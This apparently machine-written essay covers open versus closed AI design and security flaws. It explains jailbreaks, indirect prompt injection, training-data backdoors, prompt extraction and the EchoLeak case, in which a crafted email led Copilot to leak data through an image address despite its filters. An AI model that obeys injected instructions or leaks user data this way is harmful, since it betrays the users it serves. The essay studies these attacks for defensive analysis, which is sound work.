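# Open and Closed Design of AI Systems: Effects on Security Flaws and Their Discovery

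## What can be open or closed in an AI system, and what counts as a flaw

An AI system is software built around one or more trained models. Its developers decide how much of its code, model weights, training data and defences to publish, and whether to build it as one piece or as separate parts. Both decisions affect how many flaws the system has, who finds them first, and whether anyone repairs them. A flaw is any property of a system that lets someone make it break its security or safety requirements. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit in practice.

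Hall and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the dispute over publication back to nineteenth-century military ciphers. Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Advocates of open AI models often argue against it by analogy with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report flaws. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reject that analogy for a language model as a whole, but allow that it may hold for individual pieces of code around and inside the training process.

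### The layers of an email assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The assistant searches its user's email and calendar and acts on the user's behalf. When the user tells it to reply to a message with the information the sender wants, it reads the message to find out what that is, searches recent mail and sends the reply. Companies already sell such assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed in *EchoLeak*, can read the emails and files that its user can open.

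Such an assistant has seven layers. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The training data are the text the model learned from, mostly material collected from the internet, followed by smaller sets of example answers and of judgements about which answer is better. The training pipeline is the code and settings used to filter this data and run the training. The serving software loads the weights and runs the model on each request. The agent code connects the model to the mailbox, giving it messages to read and carrying out searches and sending emails for it. The system prompt is a standing instruction in ordinary language, such as never to send attachments outside the company, which the application's designer places before everything else the model reads. Filters check text on its way in and out. Copilot has a classifier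 that checks its input for injected instructions and a second filter that removes or redacts certain output.

A developer can publish or withhold each layer separately. A firm might download published weights, run them on open-source serving software, and keep its agent code, system prompt and filters secret. Another might publish its agent code and system prompt but rent a model that only the model's developer can inspect. A withheld layer can still become known. In prompt extraction, for example, an attacker gets a model to reveal its system prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the standard attacks.

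The term "closed model" obscures some of this layering. Outsiders can query a closed model only through an interface its developer runs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as an entire system that takes in text, handles it with a hidden procedure, and outputs text. The procedure may involve several models as well as processing before and after them. If the email assistant refuses a request, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter produced the refusal.

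Security researchers use the term black-box access for access to only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internals, most importantly its weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of partial knowledge between the two, and they treat an attacker's knowledge separately from an attacker's capabilities. Published weights give an attacker both, since anyone who can read them can also alter them. The developer of a closed model can also give a government auditor access to its internals under a confidentiality agreement, without showing them to anyone else.

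### Levels of transparency

For the model itself, Zingg and colleagues distinguish three components, each of which can be open or closed. Open weights means that the developer publishes the trained weights, so anyone can run, inspect and adapt the model. Open data means that the developer publishes the data from every stage of training, or at least a large portion of them. Open pipeline means that the developer publishes what else an outsider needs to understand how the model was made, including at least documentation and the code for data processing, training, evaluation, loading and serving. The table groups the eight possible combinations, with examples from the survey by Zingg and colleagues, which describes the situation in October 2026.

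| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Closed | One or both open | One or both open | No notable example |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Ai2's OLMo series |

Most models in common use sit in the first, third or last row. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and the pipeline. A fully transparent model has all three components published. People often call a model "open source" when its developer has released the weights but neither the training code nor the datasets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for models whose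 training process is public.

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. A file of weights is of little use alone, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* counts a model as open-weight only if the release includes the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Zingg and colleagues class NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent even though NVIDIA lacks the rights to redistribute some of the training data. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the content at those addresses can change or disappear. Even a complete release may be partly opaque, because developers often train on text generated by another, less transparent model.

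The scheme also covers only part of the email assistant. It includes the model and the code that produced and serves it, but not the company's own agent code or system prompt. A company can therefore use a fully transparent model in an assistant and keep the rest of the assistant secret.

### Coding errors and learned behaviour

A coding error is a mistake in instructions that somebody wrote. If the agent code fetches whatever mailbox a request names without checking that it belongs to the person asking, any employee can read the director's mail. An engineer can identify the missing check and add it. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain, so AI systems have errors of this kind too. Some are very close to the model. Certain file formats for storing weights can carry executable code, so a serving program that opens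 a malicious file can give the file's author control of the machine. The fault is in the format and the loading software, and converting the weights to a safer format removes it.

Developers cannot fix a flaw in learned behaviour by correcting a line of code, because the rule that determines how a model responds to an input arose in training and is spread across the weights. Three flaws of this kind recur in the literature.

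A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. For example, an employee asks an email assistant for a message that will trick colleagues into revealing their passwords. The assistant refuses, but writes the message when the employee presents the request as a scene in a novel.

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a model processes lead it to act against its user's interest. For example, a stranger might send an email that tells an AI assistant to forward the latest invoice, and the assistant might do so while summarising the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the attacker types instructions directly into the model. They attribute much of the problem to LLMs receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and they compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old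 attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a system and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker could seed public web pages with examples that later enter an assistant's training data, so that the assistant treats any email containing a certain odd phrase as coming from the director. Ordinary programs can also contain backdoors, but there a reviewer has readable code to search.

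Real incidents can combine a coding or design fault with learned behaviour. In EchoLeak, an attack that Reddy and Gujral studied, an outsider sent one crafted email to an employee of a company that used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, the model followed the email's instructions and put an image into its answer, with the information encoded in the image's web address. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, without a click, which sent the information outside the company. The model's tendency to follow the email's instructions was learned behaviour, but the leak also depended on ordinary software that loaded outside images, and on ways around the classifier and the rules for removing links.

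There is disagreement over whether flaws should be attributed to AI models or to the applications that use them, and this affects which flaws are officially recorded. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA, which itself publishes models, argues that a jailbroken model is only doing what its parameters dictate, and that the failure lies in the application that exposed it without adequate controls. In NVIDIA's view, an identifier for the model would in most cases only restate that all models are open to a known family of attacks. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately planted backdoors, because users can identify and avoid a specific poisoned weights file. A CVE Program working group leans the same way.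 According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, it stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's argument depends on a narrow reading of the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also includes conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak could qualify if a developer's rules about what its model may write count as a security policy. An assistant that writes the fraudulent email has broken a safety requirement and therefore has a flaw, whether or not the catalogue lists it.

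### Modular and monolithic design

In a monolithic design, one program or model does everything with one set of permissions. A monolithic email assistant, for example, is a single model that reads incoming mail, searches the archive and sends replies, so anything that affects how it reads mail can also affect what it sends. A modular design divides the system into parts with defined interfaces and separate permissions. One component might read a stranger's email and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the sender's name and the document requested. A second component has permission to send replies but never receives the email's text. Ordinary code between the two checks the recipient against a list. Adding filters does not make a system modular if the model behind them keeps every permission.

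Modularity can limit the damage that one flaw does, at the price of more interfaces to get right, but it is independent of openness. Four versions of the assistant make the point:

- Open and modular: a public code repository contains separate reading and sending components, each running an open-weight model.
- Open and monolithic: a hobbyist publishes a short script that gives one open-weight model full control of a mailbox.
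- Closed and modular: a vendor divides reading from sending in the same way but shows customers only the finished product.
- Closed and monolithic: a vendor gives one secret model every permission and publishes nothing.

A customer may be unable to tell the two closed products apart. A difference in the number of attacks on open and closed assistants would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of publication unless the assistants compared divided permissions internally in the same way.

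### Flaws present, found, exploited and fixed

Claims that one system is "more secure" than another tend to conflate four quantities: the flaws present in a system, the flaws that have been found, the flaws that attackers found before defenders did, and the flaws that have been fixed. Hall and colleagues write that a system is vulnerable because the flaw exists, not because somebody happened to find a particular attack. Whether a flaw is found depends partly on its discoverability, the effort a given person needs to find it. The developer's own engineer may spot the missing mailbox check in the code within a few minutes, while an outsider with black-box access may need weeks of trial and error.

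EchoLeak reached these stages at different times. Willison (2025) records that the research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and that the fix was in place by 11 June. For part of those five months, the flaw had been found but not fixed. This gap is normal in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Researchers therefore probably found the flaw before attackers did, though a successful attacker would have had good reason to keep quiet.

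A count of published vulnerabilities includes only flaws that someone has found and disclosed. Suppose two email assistants have 100 flaws each. Many people examine the first and find 40 flaws. Attackers find 5 of these first, and the developer fixes 35. The few people who examine the second find 10 flaws. Attackers find 6 of these first, and the developer fixes 4. If all the flaws found are published, the first assistant appears four times as bad, even though it has 65 flaws left and the second has 96. These figures are invented, and others with the same published counts would favour the second assistant.

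Search effort can change the number of flaws found even when the software stays the same. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* exists because AI companies may now discover vulnerabilities faster than the catalogue's procedures can handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes the US official in charge of coordinating such disclosures, who said that reports had grown rapidly over the past year and that he expected AI tools to add to that growth. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* notes that AI models do not always find the same flaws in the same code.

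The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on who counts them and how. Many of the organisations that assign CVE identifiers are suppliers recording defects in their own products, so the total depends partly on their willingness to disclose them. The CVE Program tells these organisations to consider whether two problems can be fixed independently when deciding whether to count one vulnerability or two. It also advises against counting the ability to evade an inherently imperfect detection technique, which would normally exclude a method of getting an email past an injection classifier.

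Such rules suit coding errors, where one missing check is one flaw and needs one repair. Flaws in learned behaviour are harder to count. The novel-writing request that jailbroke the assistant can be reworded in countless ways, and these versions could be treated as thousands of flaws, as one, or as a symptom of a broader problem in the weights. The test of independent repair helps little, because developers can rarely remove one such behaviour from a trained model without affecting others.

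## The arguments for secrecy and for open scrutiny, and two models that test them

Counts of published flaws cannot show whether secrecy protects a system, so both sides have relied mostly on argument and professional experience. Security specialists turned against secrecy decades ago, yet Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, found little written evidence to support that consensus. Two mathematical models test the arguments. In the model that Ross Anderson of Cambridge University presented in 2002, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. In the model that Park and Park published in October 2026, closing a system makes an attacker more likely to find a flaw before a defender does.

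### The argument for secrecy

The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. To find a flaw, an attacker must first learn something about how the system works.
2. Withholding the design makes this more expensive to learn.
3. Attackers have limited time and money, so when the cost rises they find fewer flaws, or find them later.
4. Withholding the design costs the defenders less than it costs the attackers.

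The email assistant's agent code never checks who owns a mailbox. If the company keeps that code secret, an attacker can find the flaw only by trial and error, while the company's own engineers can still read the code. The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because secrecy makes the flaw just as hard to find for outsiders who would have reported it.

Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, describes a defence of that premise based on a Wild West analogy. Bandits can gather their whole force against any one bank, while the sheriff's men have to guard every bank. An attacker can likewise concentrate on one neglected component. Volunteers mostly fix failures that annoy them, so few will examine the Linux drivers for smartcard devices as closely as a hostile government might. Anderson replies that a large community may include people willing to do even dull work, and that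 concentration helps attackers only if they are better than defenders at choosing where to look.

Hall and colleagues favour transparency but grant that secrecy can work in a narrow sense. If a developer builds a system with the best available protections and keeps the design secret, attackers may well have a harder time, because they must work out the design first. They still advise against relying on this, because an owner who treats secrecy as the main protection gets a false sense of security. They also point to decades of experience showing that secrecy weakens systems indirectly, by changing how people build and examine them. The first objection doesn't rule out secrecy as an extra layer on top of sound defences. The second is more serious, since the indirect weakening could outweigh the benefit of that layer.

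### The argument for open scrutiny

The oldest part of the opposing argument concerns design. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and that its theft by the enemy should cause no trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can issue another, but replacing the encryption method takes far longer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used."

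Under Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim, a designer should assume that attackers know how the system works. Neither implies that publishing a design makes it safer, and a company can follow both while publishing nothing. An email assistant meets Kerckhoffs's standard if a stranger who has read all its code still cannot open a mailbox without the owner's password. It fails if the stranger can get in just by learning the address of an unprotected administration page.

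The argument for publication also depends on a claim about how people find flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond made that claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1998) and called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The reasoning is that people notice different things, publication lets more of them look, those who find flaws report them, and the maintainers repair them. Anderson offers some support for the premise that people notice different things. A program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and then quickly show several bugs when a second person takes over.

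The later steps can fail. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist whom Hall and colleagues cite, warned that open source improves security only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Cryptographers organize this kind of study through multi-round contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Every entrant must publish a full description of its method, and the whole field tries to break the candidates. Companies then use the vetted methods, even in products whose design they otherwise keep secret.

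Another argument for open scrutiny is that it encourages discipline. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, which would reduce the number of flaws before anyone starts searching. Vendors also have a reason to fix flaws if they expect outsiders to publish them. In a 2004 article that Park and Park quote, Schneier recalled that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and leave them unfixed, until outsiders began to publish them routinely. The incentive to write carefully depends on the code being published, but a vendor that keeps its code secret can still face the publication of its flaws.

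### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search the same product for flaws over a long time. He used reliability growth theory, which describes how software becomes more dependable as testers find and remove its faults. Engineers in that field had observed that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it averages 100,000 hours between failures.

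Suppose each flaw has its own rate ε, the chance that an hour of searching finds it. A flaw with a rate of 1/10 takes ten hours to find on average. If developers fix every flaw as soon as somebody finds it, a flaw survives t hours of searching with probability e^(−εt). The failure rate E, the chance that the next hour of searching finds a flaw, is then the sum of ε × e^(−εt) over all the flaws.

After long testing, most of this sum comes from flaws whose average discovery time is close to t. Testers have almost certainly removed the easy flaws, and very hard flaws have rates too small to add much. If difficulty is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000, the sum is about K/t, where K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code.

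In the main text of both papers, Anderson prints the sum without the factor ε. That version gives the expected number of surviving flaws, not the rate at which people find them. The appendix to *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* has the correct form. There the density of flaws at rate ε is about K/ε, and the failure rate is

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K × ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Anderson also shows that E cannot exceed a constant divided by t, whatever the mix of flaws. He argues that E stays near this ceiling over a wide range of t, as long as the program has many flaws and far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

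Suppose that closing the system makes every flaw λ times harder to find, for everyone. Each surviving flaw is λ times harder to hit, which divides the failure rate by λ. But t hours of searching now find only as many flaws as t/λ hours did before, so more flaws survive. The failure rate is therefore (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t, the same as for the open system.

If K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 5, the top of the range Anderson cites for mature software, the next flaw in the open version takes 10,000 hours to find on average. Testers of the closed version have done the equivalent of 2,000 hours of open testing. With the source code, they would find the next flaw in another 2,000 hours on average, but without it they need five times as long, or 10,000 hours. The closed version contains about K × ln 5, or 1.6K, more flaws, but an attacker needs just as long to find one.

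The cancellation depends on closure slowing both testers and attackers. Suppose the vendor's engineers have the source code and search for 10,000 hours, and only the attackers lack it. The engineers remove as many flaws as the testers of the open version did, so finding the next one would take an attacker 10,000 hours with the source code and 50,000 without it. The failure rate is K/(λt), and secrecy has made the product five times as hard to attack. The argument for secrecy succeeds here because its fourth premise is true.

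Anderson expected this advantage to fade. A commercial product passes from dozens of in-house testers to perhaps tens of thousands of outside testers who lack the source, and even if λ were 100, their combined effort would soon outweigh the in-house testing. The same formula applies when engineers with the source search for D hours and outsiders who report what they find search for U hours. An attacker then needs (λD + U)/K hours to find the next flaw in a closed product and (D + U)/K hours in an open one. With K = 1, D = 10,000, U = 1,000,000 and λ = 5, these come to 1,050,000 and 1,010,000 hours, so secrecy makes the attacker's search about 4% longer.

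If secrecy also drives outside testers away, it helps only while the defence loses fewer than (λ − 1) × D hours of their work, which in this example is just 40,000 hours out of a million. Closing the code carries little risk for a vendor with few outside helpers, but it offers little benefit to one with many.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure holds only if there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent, people discover them at random, and developers fix them at once. He did not claim that it holds for real systems. He compared it to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, a seller earns the same on average from any well-behaved auction. Yet real auctions of mobile-phone spectrum raised huge sums in the UK and Denmark and very little in the Netherlands and Austria. The auction theorem is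 useful because it directs attention to the conditions that fail, and Anderson wanted his result to do the same for software.

Some departures from the ideal change K, the quality of the code. Open projects may attract more skilled and motivated programmers, while commercial deadlines make even good programmers less careful. Most flaws are in new code, and commercial vendors tend to add features as fast as they can, while volunteers more often write what they need. A vendor that adds code faster will have a less dependable product, however long testing continues. These effects favour open systems, although access to the source also helps an attacker identify the newest code.

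Other departures change how well people search. Linux users may be more willing to report a fault than Windows users, who often just restart the machine. But hostile testers find more flaws than friendly ones, and evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding them than the people who attack a product after its release. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and worked hard to break the encryption. So a closed system can also attract intense scrutiny, though from people with little reason to report their findings to the vendor.

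Real flaws are also related to one another. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with specialised cryptographic processors, which few people outside the payment industry examined for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Obscurity had kept defenders away as well as attackers, and its protection ended suddenly. But related flaws sometimes help defenders. When most reported vulnerabilities in operating systems involved stack overflows, in which an input overruns the memory set aside for it, researchers and chip designers could work on defences against the whole class.

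The formula K/t describes the long run, but delays can matter more in the short run. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can read the Linux source to see whether it applies, but checking Windows takes laborious experiments. Repair is also slow. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Many customers also postpone patches because a patch might stop a critical system from working. Opening the source also has transaction costs. Outside testers with access to it would report many more bugs at the start. Reliability would soon settle at its old level, but only after the vendor's staff had done much more repair work, so a vendor might reasonably stay closed.

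Vendors' incentives mostly weaken the case for closed systems. Anderson's group had long dealt with vendors that kept quiet about flaws and shipped a fix only when forced to, for example by television coverage. One vendor spent an entire grace period before publication arguing internally about which department was to blame. Firms racing for market share release a product once it is good enough, and accept increasingly severe bugs as the release date approaches. But a paid team is easier to coordinate than volunteers, and may do better once the excitement of a new project has worn off.

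More of these effects favour openness than secrecy, but Anderson did not measure how large they are. He called for data, especially studies of code that had split into open and closed versions.

### Whether finding flaws prevents attacks

The argument for scrutiny assumes that it is good for defenders to find flaws. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, questioned this in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw and must decide whether to report it.

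If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix. The announcement also tells every attacker that the flaw exists, and many users install the fix late or never. Call the cost of the resulting break-ins C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there is some probability p_r that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. The attacker then exploits it privately for a time, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase follows anyway. If nobody rediscovers the flaw, silence costs nothing. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost only if

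p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

With C_pub = 100 and C_priv = 25, the chance of rediscovery would have to exceed 80%. Rescorla thought the actual chance was far lower. If flaws are found in random order, the chance that anyone rediscovers a given flaw is at most the share of all flaws that people find during the product's life. If they find 40 out of 1,000, the chance is at most 4%. Rescorla could not rule out from his data that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

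Anderson gives an extreme example of how this could happen. Suppose a system has a million flaws and each takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who search for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, which reduces the failure rate by 0.1% and gives them about a 0.1% chance of having removed the flaw that the attacker finds. Open scrutiny would achieve very little here, and announcing fixes would help attackers target users who had not installed them.

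Critics concentrated on the claim about rediscovery. Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla had assumed a very low probability of rediscovery. On another list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, the bugs he found were strongly correlated with the bugs others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that had received too little study.

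The following year, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment of Cambridge used Microsoft's patch announcements to show, roughly, that different people often find the same vulnerability within a short time. He also criticised Rescorla's data, which often had the wrong dates for when a flaw entered a program and when somebody found it. With cleaner data on one operating system, he found signs that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking, although he did not consider the result conclusive.

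Rescorla's inequality is sound, and the dispute is about its inputs. Rediscovery is more likely when researchers and attackers use the same techniques. C_pub depends on slow patching. If a vendor runs the software on its own servers and fixes the flaw before anyone publishes it, C_pub is close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies a report. Rescorla also left out the pressure that publication puts on vendors, seeing no good evidence for it. Ozment cites a study by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to issue a patch and quicker to do so.

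### Who chooses to search

Anderson's formula takes the amount of searching as an input. Park and Park instead use game theory to model who chooses to search which system. In their game, each player chooses the action that is best for them given what the others do. The game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

The simplest version has two hackers and two systems that differ only in openness. Examining the open system is free, and examining the closed one costs k. Each hacker is either good and reports a flaw so the owner can fix it, or bad and exploits or sells it. Each has a private level of skill and may examine one system. A hacker who is alone on a system is certain to find its flaw first. If both choose the same system, the more skilled one is more likely to be first. Being first is worth V_B to a bad hacker and V_G to a good one, with V_B > V_G.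 Park and Park base this inequality on interviews in which ethical hackers described the sums offered for important vulnerabilities as life-changing. Those who report them may get only a modest bounty and some professional credit.

A hacker has a chance P_open of being first on the open system and P_closed of being first on the closed one. The expected payoffs are V × P_open and V × P_closed − k, so the closed system is the better choice for the hacker if P_closed exceeds P_open by more than k/V. With V_B = 10, V_G = 3 and k = 2, this threshold is 0.2 for a bad hacker and about 0.67 for a good one.

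| P_closed − P_open | Bad hacker chooses | Good hacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Open | Open |
| Between 0.2 and 0.67 | Closed | Open |
| Above 0.67 | Closed | Closed |

For example, two equally skilled hackers might each have a chance of 0.5 on the open system and 0.9 on the closed one. The bad hacker expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 from the open system and 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 from the closed one, and so chooses the closed one. The good hacker expects 1.5 from the open system and 0.7 from the closed one, and so stays with the open one. Secrecy therefore deters the hacker who would have reported the flaw but not the one who would exploit it.

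Lemma 1 states the general result for two hackers. If V_B ≥ 2k, a hacker who finds a flaw is more likely to be bad in the closed system than in the open one. The proof rules out equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice. If both hackers always chose the closed system, either could switch to the open one and win it at no cost. If both always chose the open system, a bad hacker could switch to the closed one, face no competition, and gain 10 − 2 = 8. The least skilled bad hacker expects less than 5 from sharing the open system and would therefore gain more by switching. Some levels of skill must therefore fall in the middle row of the table, where good and bad hackers choose different systems.

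The exception is when V_B < 2k. With k = 6, a bad hacker alone on the closed system would gain 4, while an even contest on the open system is worth 5. If skill makes little enough difference, everyone stays with the open system and nobody finds the flaw in the closed one. Secrecy then protects the closed system, as its defenders claim. But the exception no longer applies if the target becomes valuable enough, for example if V_B rises to 20 while k stays at 6. Park and Park consider costs high enough for the exception unrealistic, because people have long found vulnerabilities in proprietary products.

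Lemma 1 does not show that attackers succeed more often against closed systems, because it covers only flaws that somebody finds. Suppose that somebody finds the flaw in an open system every time and is bad in 20% of cases, while somebody finds the flaw in a closed system 30% of the time and is bad in half of those. The closed system has the worse ratio, but bad hackers win it only 15% of the time. Theorem 1 deals with this by letting the number of hackers grow. It also lets the two systems differ in value and lets motivation vary from person to person, with bad hackers tending to have more of it. In every equilibrium:

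- Among systems in which somebody finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be good in the open one.
- If the average number of hackers is large enough, the overall probability that a good hacker finds the flaw first is higher for the open system.
- If, in addition, very high motivation is sufficiently rarer among good hackers than among bad ones, the overall probability that a bad hacker finds the flaw first is higher for the closed system.

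This happens because, as more hackers examine the open system, each has a smaller chance of being the first to find a flaw there, so the most motivated find it worthwhile to accept the cost k of examining the closed one. With enough hackers, somebody almost certainly finds a flaw in each system. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%. The outcome then depends on who the hackers are. Those who examine the closed system are highly motivated, and bad hackers are more common in that group. Theorem 2 extends the result to many systems with different values and costs.

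Park and Park estimate how many hackers this takes when one in five is bad. If bad hackers are on average twice as motivated as good ones and k = 1, between 7 and 24 are enough, depending on how much skill matters. If good hackers are almost as motivated as bad ones and k = 2, the number can reach 4,303. These are cautious upper limits. The size of the effect also depends on motivation. If bad hackers' motivation averages 2 and good hackers' averages 1.5, the formulas imply that in a very large population bad hackers would be first in about a third of closed systems and a fifth of open ones. If the good hackers' average rises to 1.9, bad hackers would be first in 22% of closed systems and 20% of open ones.

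The theorems also require that some good hackers, however few, can examine open systems without effort. Park and Park justify this by noting that people often discover flaws by accident. If examining a system takes everyone even a little effort, then in a very large population only the most motivated hackers do it, and the mix of good and bad hackers becomes the same for open and closed systems. Park and Park expect their result to hold in populations of ordinary size, but they do not prove it.

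### What the two models measure and omit

Anderson measures how long it takes for anyone to find the next flaw, while Park and Park measure who finds a flaw first, however long that takes. Neither measures the damage an attack does or the number of flaws left at the end.

By Anderson's formula, a vendor can make up for losing some outside testers if its own engineers have searched enough with the source code. Park and Park give a reason to expect that the testers who leave will mostly be those who would have reported what they found. But they leave out the vendor's engineers. In their game every hacker faces the same k for the closed system, so nobody works for its owner and can read the code without facing k. Their result therefore applies best to a vendor that depends on outsiders to find its flaws, while Anderson's case of defenders who keep the source fits a vendor with a large and capable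 team of its own.

Park and Park also define openness broadly, to include paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them, as well as publishing the design. A vendor could do the first two and still keep its code secret. In the example with V_B = 10 and V_G = 3, a bounty worth 7 would give good hackers as much to gain from the closed system as bad ones, which would remove the difference behind Lemma 1. So the game is stronger evidence against discouraging researchers than against withholding source code.

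Both models assume that a flaw gets fixed once a defender has found it. Park and Park do not model what happens after discovery, and count a good hacker's success as a success for security. In Anderson's model, λ cancels only because searching removes flaws. If nobody fixed them, an open system's failure rate would stay at the sum of all the rates ε, and a closed system's would stay at that sum divided by λ. With λ = 5, attackers would find flaws in the open system five times as fast as in the closed one, however long defenders had searched. Developers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, though often late, but they often cannot fix behaviour that a model has learned in training.

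## What the record of open and closed software shows

Neither model shows how large these effects are in real software. The evidence comes from vulnerability databases, attack logs and the histories of individual products, and there is less of it than either camp's confidence suggests.

### A comparison of 17 packages

Guido Schryen's studies came closest to comparing similar open and closed software. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) analysed the published vulnerabilities of eight open and nine closed packages, and *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) added data on patches. Schryen chose the packages by hand because most software has too few recorded flaws to analyse, or no counterpart of the other type that does the same job. The packages are widely used browsers, email programs, web servers, office suites, operating systems and databases.

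He took his data on flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database as it stood at the end of January 2009. The database adds severity scores and other details to the CVE catalogue. He looked for patches on vendors' sites and elsewhere, and counted a flaw as unpatched if he had found none by the end of February.

He measures frequency by the mean time between disclosures, which is the number of days since a version's release divided by the number of flaws published in that time. For example, OpenOffice 2 had been out for about 1,200 days and had 19 published flaws, or one every 63 days. The table gives his figures for four pairs. "Highly severe" means a score of at least 7 out of 10.

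| Product | Source code | Mean days between disclosures | Highly severe | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 13.29 | 46% | 66% |
| Firefox 2 | Open | 5.16 | 37% | 20% |
| IIS 5 (web server) | Closed | 40.90 | 36% | 48% |
| Apache 2 (web server) | Open | 40.63 | 19% | 26% |
| MS Office 2003 | Closed | 19.22 | 68% | 4% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 63.16 | 63% | 21% |
| Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 120.73 | 39% | 65% |
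| Thunderbird 1 | Open | 13.79 | 47% | 5% |

The time between disclosures does not show which products are more secure, and neither do other counts of published flaws. Flaws were disclosed more than twice as often in Firefox as in Internet Explorer, equally often in the web servers, and a third as often in OpenOffice as in Microsoft Office. OpenOffice may have had few flaws, or few people looking for them, since Microsoft Office was a far more valuable target. Firefox may have had more flaws than Internet Explorer, or its developers may have been more willing to announce the ones they found themselves.

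Schryen warns that a fair comparison would have to account for the severity of the flaws, the size of each program and its appeal to people who search for flaws. He had reliable figures on size and market share for only a few packages. The dates are also doubtful. The first ten flaws in the database for Oracle 10g all appeared on the same day, about 200 days after its release, and Schryen thinks people had found them much earlier. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a 2010 study of popular open and closed products, supports his warning. It analyzes the period from a version's release to its fourth disclosed flaw, and attributes a much greater role to factors outside the software than to the software itself.

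The CVE catalogue also omits some known flaws in open software. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes missing and delayed entries, which leave other projects that use the flawed code without a prompt warning.

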